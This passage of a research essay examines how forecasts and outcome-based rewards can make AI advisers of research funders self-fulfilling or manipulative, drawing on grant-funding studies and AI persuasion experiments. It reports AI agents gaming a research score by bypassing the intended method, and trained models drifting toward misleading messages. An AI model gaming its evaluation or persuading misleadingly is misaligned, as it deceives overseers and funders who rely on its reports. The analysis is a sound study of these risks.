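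In simulations with two outcomes and linear response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors could be as large as the limit allowed for influences up to one half. They also simulated 948 random response functions with five outcomes. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities, was 0.10. In these cases, a limit based only on the forecaster's influence exceeded the actual error by about 0.40 on average. These are toy models, so the numbers are a rough guide to how serious the problem could be, not an estimate for any real forecaster.

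Another possibility is to design a better scoring rule, which works in principle for an event with two outcomes. If the designer knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, a proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. But the reward for accuracy then varies greatly with the probability being forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well at some probabilities and badly at others. The researchers prove that every rule this accurate has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

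For three outcomes, however, no proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain size for every response function with a given limit on influence. When influence is weak, this unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the influence. This matters because few interesting questions about research have only two answers. A forecast of whether each of directions A and B will succeed has four possible outcomes. A funder could ask about each direction separately, but the forecasts would still interact if A and B competed for the same money.

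### Honesty without a choice of outcome

All these results assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast will affect the world and uses that knowledge. An AI system trained only on historical data might never learn to do that, and Oesterheld and colleagues describe several procedures that don't reward a forecaster for changing outcomes. In each, the forecaster adjusts its forecast to the outcomes while treating them as fixed. Retraining works this way, and a prediction market approximately does too if each trader is too small to move the price much. Under suitable conditions, both lead to fixed points or close to them.

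Such a system would be honest, and it wouldn't choose among fixed points for reasons of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues think this would probably make it safer. But the fixed point it reaches still depends on something, which in the cubic example was the starting forecast. A funder who wanted the direction to succeed would have to know about the 60% threshold and start the process above it. Other proposals would prevent the forecast from influencing the event at all, for instance by sometimes withholding it.

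Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, answers Morgenstern more completely. The 1954 papers showed that a correct forecast exists when the response function is continuous, whereas Perdomo shows how to find calibrated forecasts without requiring continuity. His method learns from repeated forecasts and their results, and quadrupling the data cuts its error by about half. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many separate groups of cases. His setting allows forecasts to affect outcomes but not the known features of a case, so it would cover funding that follows a forecast but not researchers who exaggerate their early results to get a better forecast.

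The method handles jumps by randomising. If the funder gives A the money only when the forecast is below 50%, no single forecast is correct, but a forecaster could announce just under 50% four times out of five and exactly 50% otherwise. A would get the money in 80% of cases and succeed in 50% of them overall (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1), which matches a forecast of about 50%. But the forecaster would have caused A to lose the money in one case out of five just to make the forecast match the success rate.

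Perdomo's example shows how little a calibrated forecast may be worth. He imagines an event whose true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, or 51% if the forecast is exactly 50%. Switching at random between 50% and a hair above it gives a forecast that is calibrated to any desired precision. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in that world, because it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasting either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01. Someone who looked only at the calibrated forecaster's data might conclude that the event was a coin toss.

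A funder therefore can't tell from calibration whether a better outcome was available. Accuracy is a better guide to how predictable the world has become, but predictions of 0% and 100% are equally accurate in Perdomo's example, even though for a research direction one means failure that looks certain and the other means success that looks certain. Fybish and Susnjak summarise a dispute over how forecasters should handle the influence of their forecasts. One side welcomes it as a way to bring about good results, and the other tries to cancel it out. Fybish and Susnjak also report Khosrowi's objections that the first approach may let people's values undermine a model's credibility and that the second may give up real benefits.

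A funder who took the first view could pay the forecaster for success, since Perdomo's framework allows a reward that depends on the outcome instead of the forecast's accuracy. In the cubic example, the best announcement would again be 100%, because that produces the highest chance of success. The same would be true for any other direction where more optimism always attracts more support, so A and B would get identical forecasts, which wouldn't help the funder choose between them.

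## How much of success comes from the resources

In the running example, which uses illustrative numbers, funding adds 50 percentage points to A's chance of success and would add 65 to B's. If the true effect were two or three points, ranking directions by their past successes would still put most of them in roughly the right order, and self-fulfilling evaluation would be a minor problem. Researchers have measured the effect of money fairly well for individual scientists and their projects, but the evidence for whole research directions comes mainly from history.

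The gap in success between funded and unfunded scientists is large, but it is a misleading measure of how much success comes from resources. *Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (Cushman, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of US grant applicants between 2009 and 2012. Those who already held a grant had about a 50% chance of winning in the next cycle, compared with about 7% for new or recently unfunded applicants. Cushman and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers who favour people with money. But grant holders presumably also include more of the strongest scientists, and the gap alone can't separate favouritism from merit.

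### Applicants on either side of a funding line

A better method compares applicants who only just won a grant with those who only just missed one. Like comparing research directions on either side of a funding line, this works only if small differences in score reflect little difference in quality, and there is some evidence that this is true. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* examined grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. If the agency had funded only the half of these that reviewers ranked highest, a grant that ended up in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the agency had chosen at random.

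Many funders don't follow the ranking exactly. Researchers then compare all applicants just above the line with all those just below it, whether or not they got the grant, and divide the difference in later output by the difference in the chance of a grant. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and later output by half a paper, the grant adds about one paper, as long as the score affects output only through the grant.

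An applicant who misses one grant can often find another, so the method measures the value of a particular grant rather than of funding in general. It also tracks people rather than research directions. A scientist who loses a grant for work on B may publish just as many papers on something else, in which case the scientist's publication count would not show that B had lost a researcher.

### What a grant does for later funding

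Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested how much an early grant contributes to later success in the Netherlands, where one national programme is the main source of money for young scientists. It offers an early-career grant of €250,000 to recent PhDs, and everyone above a strict cutoff wins. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. Four years after the first competition, the winners had collected about €40,000 more in further grants, and after eight years the gap had grown to about €180,000, not counting the original €250,000. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the first competition,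 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such differences in later funding, which makes the gap hard to explain by ability.

Some of the losers had stopped trying. Only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and this was not because they had left academia or the country. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. So discouragement explains perhaps a third of the 16-point gap between the winners' and losers' shares of mid-career grant recipients, or about half if the extra applicants would have succeeded at the winners' rate.

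Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding line in later publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two). The winners' greater success with later committees therefore doesn't seem to come from better research, which is what is supposed to justify further funding. The first grant may itself have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write a stronger second proposal.

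The effect was much smaller in a larger test. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early-career grant later won a later-career grant, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, with about a 9% probability that winning made no difference or did harm. Most of the overall 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants.

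Traag and colleagues also built a statistical model that included applicants far from the funding line. The model inferred each applicant's quality from review scores and citations, so its results depend on how closely those track quality. The Matthew effect persisted under a range of assumptions. The effect arose mainly because winners were more likely to apply again. An applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years after winning, compared with 29% after losing. Winning did not raise later review scores.

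The Dutch effect may have been so much larger because losing does more harm where one programme dominates. Another possible reason is that most of the other funders had no strict cutoff, which makes it harder to identify the closest cases. Traag and colleagues also followed applicants only within each funder, so they would have missed rejected applicants who succeeded elsewhere. That would exaggerate the effect they found, so it can't explain why theirs was smaller.

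Discouragement could seriously harm research directions. If the scientists who believe in B stop applying, later committees will never see a proposal for B, however fair their reviewers are. An AI advocate wouldn't be discouraged in the same way, but its operators could produce the same result by withdrawing it after it loses.

### What a grant does for papers and discoveries

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied every application for a standard NIH research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this small effect to competition among funders, because a scientist whom the NIH turns down can often find money elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't show that biomedical scientists could do nearly as well without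 money.

Counting all the papers by everyone who worked on a grant gives a much larger effect. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records from 72 US campuses to identify these people, including students and technicians. Each additional $100,000 of NIH money led to about 0.8 more papers, mostly in the third year after the money arrived. At that rate, $1.7 million would produce about 14 papers instead of one.

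Much of the difference probably comes from whose papers are counted. Most of the increase Sattari and colleagues found was in papers that didn't list the head of the laboratory as an author, and the number of papers acknowledging the grant rose by only about 0.12 per $100,000. They compared each laboratory with itself over time and found little sign that output rose before the money came. But they had no random or near-random variation in funding, so they couldn't rule out that the NIH was good at spotting laboratories about to become more productive.

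The broader count is more useful for judging a research direction, because endorsement brings in new people as well as helping those already there. Employees received about three quarters of each additional dollar that laboratories spent directly on research. If those employees go on to publish in the same area, the direction's literature grows even when its leaders write no more than before. However, the average paper was not cited more after adjusting for its field. The 0.8 papers are also only about 3% of the 27 that an average laboratory published in a year, while $100,000 is more than a quarter of its spending.

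This is one sign of diminishing returns, where each additional dollar buys less than the one before. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants and publications of 12,720 researchers in Québec. They fitted the formula

papers = α × funding^β

where α is a constant and β shows how quickly output grows with money. If β is 1, doubling the money doubles the papers. Mongeon and colleagues found values of 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in social sciences. With a β of 0.25, doubling a researcher's money goes with about 19% more papers.

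These estimates are shaky. When Mongeon and colleagues removed unusual cases, such as researchers with large grants and few papers, β rose to 0.40 in health and 0.92 in natural sciences and engineering. For highly cited papers in the latter, it rose to 1.22, which would mean increasing returns. The estimates are also based on correlations between funding and publication, so they don't show what happens when a researcher gets more money. Productive researchers attract grants, so some of the apparent effect of money may well be due to their ability.

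In other studies too, money explains only part of the differences between scientists. Fortin and Currie (2013) found in *Big Science vs. Little Science* that the size of Canadian researchers' grants accounted for at most 28% of the variation in their scientific impact. They did not see impact level off as funding rose, but they mention an earlier finding that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers levelled off above $700,000 a year in funding.

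If returns diminish, the first money matters most. Taken literally, a β of 0.25 implies that someone with a sixteenth of the money would publish half as many papers. That might be roughly right for a scientist with a small laboratory, but not for a direction that needs a reactor, a large clinical trial or thousands of processors before it can produce any result. Losing all support could end such a direction, even if its researchers found other work and kept publishing.

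None of these studies counts discoveries. Sattari and colleagues came closest by separately counting clinical trials, systematic reviews and clinical guidelines, though a published trial may report that the treatment failed. They found that money increased the number of these publications by slightly less than it increased the number of papers in general.

### Did rejection make scientists better?

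*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that, among junior scientists who stayed active in the NIH system, those who had narrowly missed an NIH grant later had a larger share of highly cited papers than those who had narrowly won one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the grant improved research. The scientists had applied between 1990 and 2005 for grants that averaged $1.3 million over five years. Both groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near-winners' papers, and a similar gap appeared in the next five years. The near-misses each had about $270,000 less NIH money in the first five years.

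Failure may have taught the near-misses something or made them work harder. Or perhaps the weaker ones gave up, and the survivors were better on average. Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. To see whether dropout could explain the gap, they removed near-winners who had published many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. This gave the near-winners an artificial advantage, but the near-misses still did better. They concluded that dropout may have contributed to the gap but couldn't explain all of it.

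Traag and colleagues disagree, and a simplified version of their simulation shows why. It starts with 100 near-winners and 100 near-misses whose citation records have the same spread. Only the ten most-cited near-misses apply again, along with 20 near-winners chosen at random. Removing the ten least-cited of those near-winners leaves ten people in each group. But the remaining near-winners are the more-cited half of a random sample, while the near-misses are the most-cited tenth of their whole group. The near-misses therefore still look better, even though rejection did not improve anyone's work.

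Traag and colleagues found the same advantage in their data among near-misses who applied again. It disappeared when they included all the early applicants near the funding cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. The rejected scientists who came back also tended to have more-cited work before their first application. In comments that appear with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one of the study's reviewers noted that the advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

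That makes selective dropout the better general explanation, but what happened at the NIH remains unsettled because it was not among the six funders. Wang and colleagues found no differences in the earlier records of the near-misses and near-winners who stayed. The dropout gap at the NIH was also much smaller than in the simplified example, so selection would have had to be strong to produce the whole advantage. In any case, neither study found that the grant led to more highly cited work among applicants near the funding cutoff.

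Wang and colleagues also checked whether the near-misses changed topics. They found only suggestive evidence of a shift into "hot topic" areas, and it didn't explain the near-misses' higher impact. If this shift is real, it would strengthen resource feedback, because scientists who lost a grant for an unpopular direction would add to the results of a popular one.

### What false popularity can do alone

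Grants bring both money and prestige. To isolate the effect of apparent success, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) ran an online music market in which 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers reversed the true popularity ranking, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded and vice versa.

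For most songs, the false ranking was self-fulfilling, and their apparent popularity or unpopularity became real. But the market as a whole didn't settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. Even so, the false ranking did damage, because participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

An earlier experiment with 14,341 participants used genuine download counts. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts found that stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable, although the best songs rarely did poorly.

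Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from these music markets in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not which of those songs they then downloaded. That could explain why only the best songs recovered. Suppose 20% of visitors try a mediocre song near the top of the list and 10% of those download it. The song gets two downloads per 100 visitors. An excellent song near the bottom might be tried by only 5% of visitors but downloaded by 60% of those, so it gets three downloads per 100 visitors and will catch up. A merely good song, tried by 5% and downloaded by 15% of those, gets less than one download per 100 visitors and falls further behind, although listeners prefer it to the song at the top.

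In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes how a recovery can speed up if enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, because their choices give others a reason to follow. False criticism may be easier to correct than false praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who gave random first votes to more than 100,000 comments on a website. Comments given a positive first vote went on to receive more positive votes than comments left alone. A negative first vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out.

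All these corrections depend on how much time and money it takes to try the unpopular option. A listener can try the last song on a list in a few minutes, whereas a scientist may need years and a grant to try an unpopular research direction. If nobody has the time and funding to try B, it won't recover, however good it is. Even if people can try it, a modest lead in merit, like B's 20 points, may not be enough for a direction that starts with few supporters.

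### When a whole field follows one direction

Grant studies compare scientists within a field whose priorities stay roughly the same, so they can't show what happens when a field moves most of its support from one direction to another. Several such shifts are well documented, but each happened only once, which makes any estimate of how the rival direction would have done with equal support partly guesswork.

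In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns from examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programs that manipulate symbols, published a mathematical critique in 1969. They proved that simple perceptrons could not do some tasks that look easy, and they suspected, without proof, that networks with more layers would disappoint too. For more than a decade after that, most of the money and talent in artificial intelligence went into symbolic methods.

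The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) did not on their own settle whether neural networks were worth pursuing. Researchers on both sides already knew of serious limitations, and some continued to work on neural networks after the book appeared. The idea that the book had shown the whole approach to be a dead end became the official history as symbolic AI established itself. Papert later acknowledged that concern about the money and effort going into neural networks had partly motivated him and Minsky.

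If neural networks had received as much support as symbolic AI, some of their later progress might have come sooner. Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method became widely known only in 1986. Yet the networks that won over the field after 2012 also needed fast graphics processors and more than a million labelled images, which nobody could have bought in 1975. Their success refutes the claim that neural networks were a dead end, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten symbolic AI in the decade after 1975 on the same budget.

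Nuclear power is the standard example of lock-in, in which an early leader stays ahead because its rivals never get the same chance to improve. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow down neutrons. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) traced the design's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete. Cowan noted that many considered it inferior to those designs.

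Experience can keep a worse design ahead even if every buyer is sensible. Suppose each doubling in the number of reactors built to a design cuts the cost of the next one by 10%, and the leader's first reactor cost 100. After four doublings, the leader's next reactor costs about 66. A rival design that is 15% cheaper with equal experience would cost 85 for its first reactor, so the next buyer chooses the leader. With the leader's experience, the rival would cost only about 56, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for that experience. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore has to account for differences in experience as well as money.

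Some governments did back light water's rivals, so there is better evidence about them in this case. Canada built its power reactors around heavy water and ran them for decades, which shows that light water was not the only workable choice. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors did less well. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, took from 1965 to 1983 to deliver any power. But neither design had as many orders as light water or a comparable worldwide supply industry. These results therefore make it doubtful that every rival was better than light water, but they don't show how the best rival would have done with the same support.

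### When dominance does not bring success

Alzheimer's research shows that a direction can dominate a field for decades while researchers still struggle to get a result from it. The amyloid hypothesis, which Hardy and Higgins set out in 1992, is that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. The hypothesis won partly on strong evidence that amyloid has some causal role, since rare inherited mutations that affect how the body makes the fragment cause Alzheimer's early in life.

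The hypothesis guided a large share of drug development, and for many years one drug after another failed to help patients, including some that lowered amyloid as intended. The first clear sign of benefit in a large trial came only after decades of work. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported on 1,795 patients who received either an amyloid-clearing antibody or a placebo. After 18 months, patients on the antibody had declined by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on the placebo, a slowing of about 27%. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of that size.

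Money and attention could lead to more trials without making the drugs work. They may have had more influence on what counted as success. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to another antibody, aducanumab, because it reduced amyloid in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had not been persuaded that it helped patients. Reducing amyloid made sense as a measure of success mainly to people who already accepted the hypothesis.

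Nobody knows whether another direction would have produced a better treatment with the same money. Tau, a protein that forms tangles inside brain cells, was the best-known alternative target, and several antibodies against it have also failed in trials. Those failures count against some ways of targeting tau, but they don't show what thirty years of equal support would have found. The poor record of amyloid drugs doesn't show that funders chose badly either, because Alzheimer's may be so hard to treat that every direction would have had a low chance of success.

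### Which outcomes money can move

The grant studies suggest how much better an unfunded direction would have to be for a naive comparison to favour it, which depends on the measure of success. Near the Dutch funding line, winning an early grant raised the chance of a mid-career grant by 16 percentage points. A losing applicant whose merits alone made a mid-career grant ten points more likely would therefore still have had a lower chance than the winner. But on Jacob and Lefgren's estimate, a grant raised publications by only 7%, so a losing applicant who was naturally 10% more productive would still have published slightly more than the winner.

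So later funding is a poor test of whether an endorsement was right, at least where one funder dominates. Attention is also a poor test, since the song experiment shows that a false ranking can produce it without any money. Papers and citations are a somewhat better test. One grant does little to raise a scientist's own count, but a large increase in support can bring many more authors into a direction, and those authors may also sit on the committees that decide what counts as progress.

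Money can't make a false theory true, and experiments are much harder to influence when believers can't adjust the outcomes. Despite enthusiasm for the amyloid hypothesis, patients kept declining in trial after trial. But a trial tests only the drug that someone has paid to test, so a true theory can easily go untested for lack of money.

None of the grant studies found effects close to the 50 and 65 points in the running example, and those figures shouldn't be taken as typical of a single project. They are more plausible for a direction that can't begin without expensive equipment or a large team. Without support, such a direction would have almost no chance of success whatever its merits, and the funding decision would account for almost all of the difference between its record and a funded rival's.

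## Whether rewards for outcomes would pay AI advocates to persuade

If money largely decides whether a research direction succeeds, it also largely decides what an AI advocate earns from a reward that depends on that success. Outcome-based rewards are meant to make eloquence worthless, but four premises lead to the conclusion that they would pay for it anyway:

1. An advocate's arguments affect which direction gets the money.
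2. The money affects measured success.
3. The advocate's reward depends on the success of its own side.
4. Training strengthens whatever ways of arguing raise the reward, including those that mislead the funder.

All four are open to objections. The most damaging is that nobody has to tie an advocate's reward to one side.

### Can an AI advocate move the money?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in about 19,000 text conversations with online survey participants. On questions of UK policy, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had chosen the questions themselves, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a donation test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to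 the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems supplied. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

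A research funder is probably harder to persuade than a survey participant, because funders know their field, can take weeks over a decision and often hear from a rival. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about a question and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

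But an advocate only has to persuade the funder once. About four and a half months after the fundraising test, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation decision, but the charity already had the money from the first one. Rival advocates also don't always cancel out clever rhetoric. In the debates that Liu and colleagues ran, rhetorical devices shifted the verdicts even though both sides had an advocate.

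### How much the money has to matter

Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant sometimes adds little to a scientist's output. If funding hardly changes a research direction's prospects, an advocate might seem to have little to gain from winning it.

Whether an advocate gains by persuading the funder depends on what it earns if its direction succeeds without the money. Suppose A's advocate earns one point whenever A succeeds, whoever pays for the work. Winning then raises its expected reward by as much as funding raises A's chance of success, which is half a point in the running example. If A had a 58% chance without the money, winning would add only 0.02 points, and the advocate would gain little by misleading the funder.

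The advocate might instead earn the point only if the funder backs A and A succeeds. Winning is then worth 0.60 points even if the money makes no difference to A, because the advocate earns nothing if A succeeds without the funder's backing. Developers might well choose this rule because they wouldn't have to track the directions that the funder turned down. A small effect of money on success therefore protects the funder only if advocates also earn rewards when directions succeed without the funder's money.

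### What winning is worth

Suppose A's advocate finds a more persuasive way to present the same evidence, which raises A's chance of winning the money from 30% to 70%. The table shows the advocate's average reward under three possible rules and the effect on the funder.

| | A wins 30% of the time | A wins 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One point if A wins the money and succeeds | 0.18 | 0.42 |
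| One point if A succeeds, with or without the money | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| One point if A wins and succeeds, or if B wins and fails | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Chance that the funded direction succeeds | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Under all three rules, the advocate gains from an argument that makes the funder worse off. Under the first rule, the advocate's reward more than doubles, from 0.3 × 0.60 to 0.7 × 0.60, while the funder's chance of success falls by 8 percentage points because the money moved to A would have done more for B.

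A jump from 30% to 70% is very large. If rhetoric moved funding decisions by only the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured, then across a thousand decisions A's advocate would collect about 52 more rewards under the first rule, and the funder would have about 17 fewer successes.

Under that rule, winning is worth 0.80 points to B's advocate but only 0.60 to A's. If the advocates were humans deciding how hard to work, this difference might give B an advantage. But persuasive wording takes a trained AI system almost no extra effort, so training would push both advocates to argue as persuasively as they could.

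The third rule looks fairer. A's advocate is usually claiming both that A would work and that B wouldn't, and this rule pays it for being right about whichever claim the funder's choice puts to the test. If a and b are the chances that A and B succeed with funding, winning pays a on average and losing pays 1 − b. The gain from winning is therefore

a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

This gain depends on the sum of the two success rates, while comparative merit is the difference between them. The gain is 0.4 in the running example, and it would still be 0.4 if A had the 80% chance and B the 60%. The advocate therefore has as much reason to win when its side is worse as when it is better.

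When both directions are long shots, an advocate's gain from winning the argument is negative. If A has a 20% chance of success with funding and B has a 30% chance, A's advocate earns 0.2 points on average by winning and 0.7 by losing, since it is also rewarded if B is funded and fails. The same formula applies to B's advocate, so each would do best by persuading the funder to choose the other's direction. This is one reason some reward rules forbid advisers to profit from failure. Ambitious research includes many long shots, so this case could easily arise.

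### An adviser without a side

All these calculations assume that each advocate must argue for one side. Suppose instead that a single adviser may recommend either direction, and earns a point whenever the direction that the funder backs succeeds. If the funder follows the advice, recommending A earns 0.60 points on average and recommending B earns 0.80, so the adviser does best by arguing for B. Its persuasiveness now helps the funder. If better arguments raise B's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, the adviser's average reward and the funder's chance of success both rise from 0.66 to 0.74.

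This shows that rewarding outcomes does not always encourage misleading persuasion. The theory of payment rules develops the same idea through rules that give advisers a share of the funder's result. Training could even teach the adviser which direction is better. If it faced many similar decisions and sometimes recommended each direction, its rewards would reflect B's 80%.

The adviser still has no incentive to be accurate about anything except the choice. It would get the same reward for claiming that B was 99% certain to succeed, if that claim was needed to convince the funder. If a run of bad luck early in training led it to stop recommending B, it would no longer receive the rewards that could correct the mistake.

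Developers may also have good reasons to assign each advocate a fixed side. Debate relies on an opponent to expose weak arguments, and a single adviser has no opponent. Developers could keep both advocates and reward each for the funder's result. But an advocate for A that had found B to be better would then get the most reward by conceding, which would leave nobody to criticise the case for B.

AIs can end up on opposing sides even if nobody assigns the sides. The AI investigators that Asaria and colleagues built earn their reputations from their own projects, so an investigator that has worked only on direction A has a stake in A, much as a human scientist would.

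### When publicity counts as success

Even an adviser without a side can go wrong if attention inflates the measure of success. Suppose the adviser's reward depends on whether the field regards the funded direction as a success three years later. A produces striking demonstrations, and the publicity leads people to count five out of eight of A's failures as successes. Its measured success rate is then

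0.60 + 0.40 × 5/8 = 0.85

B's work is harder to publicise, so its measured rate stays at 0.80. The adviser now earns more by recommending A, and if the funder agrees, the real chance of success drops from 80% to 60%.

The inflation does harm here because it is uneven. If publicity also disguised five out of every eight of B's failures, B's measured rate would be 0.925 and the adviser would still recommend B. If the same share of failures passes for success in every direction, the better direction still has the higher measured rate. The danger is greatest when a funder compares directions whose failures are easy to present as successes with directions whose failures are obvious.

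A research score can also mislead without any publicity. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and after five more days the AI agents reached 0.97.

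Some agents gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to always choose that answer. On a task that involved judging whether code was correct, another found that it could get the answer by running the code against some tests. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic, under any practical limit the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks appeared.

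The best legitimate method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model with its production training system. The company thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial that tested only one idea. It also observed that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given, so their methods may not work elsewhere. These agents weren't competing for a budget, but an adviser rewarded according to a score like theirs would benefit from recommending whichever direction had the score that was easiest to raise.

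### How training could turn the incentive into behaviour

A trained system doesn't always learn the behaviour its reward favours, but an advocate trained by reinforcement learning would need no special mechanism to learn to persuade, because this training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a reward. Suppose the advocate wins 30% of cases when it argues plainly and 70% when it argues in a flashier style, and A succeeds in 60% of the cases where it wins the money. If the advocate earns a point each time A wins the money and succeeds, it earns 18 points per hundred cases with the plain style and 42 with the flashy one. Training will strengthen the flashy style even if the advocate has no plan to mislead anyone.

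*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simpler setting. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the messages that most readers preferred. The trained models then beat the original ones slightly more than half the time, with a highest win rate of 57.5%. By El and Zou's count, harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten cases, although they had told the models to stay truthful. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

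However, winning and misleading were only loosely linked. In one of the sales tests, a model's win rate barely changed while its share of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, so training was not reinforcing only what helped it win. The reward also depended directly on the readers' choice. An advocate rewarded only if A gets the money and succeeds must still persuade its audience, but its reward also depends on how the research goes, which makes it harder for the advocate to learn what effect its rhetoric has.

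A developer could try to avoid the problem by training a forecaster on past decisions instead of training an advocate. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which such a system could still come to steer outcomes towards its forecasts:

1. The system might compare several possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. If it can predict how the funder will react to each, the comparison will include those reactions.
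2. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records and drop the rest. This favours systems whose forecasts happened to make themselves come true.
3. The system might learn from historical data, which its forecasts could not influence, and then behave differently once it knows that people act on what it predicts.
4. Developers might build powerful models by some method other than the gradual adjustments (gradient-based updates) that they rely on today.

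Older experiments show how selection can have this effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested simple learners that had to cooperate or defect in each round of a game. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point but raised the next round's by a full point. The training counted only the current round, so the learners should always have defected, and ordinary learners almost always did.

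The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward was the same. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, so in their terms the new training method had revealed a hidden incentive.

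Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection happened after every round, before they could benefit from cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already collecting the extra point and looks like a strong performer. A research laboratory could accidentally select in a similar way if it keeps the advocates whose directions are doing well today, because this favours advocates that won money in the past.

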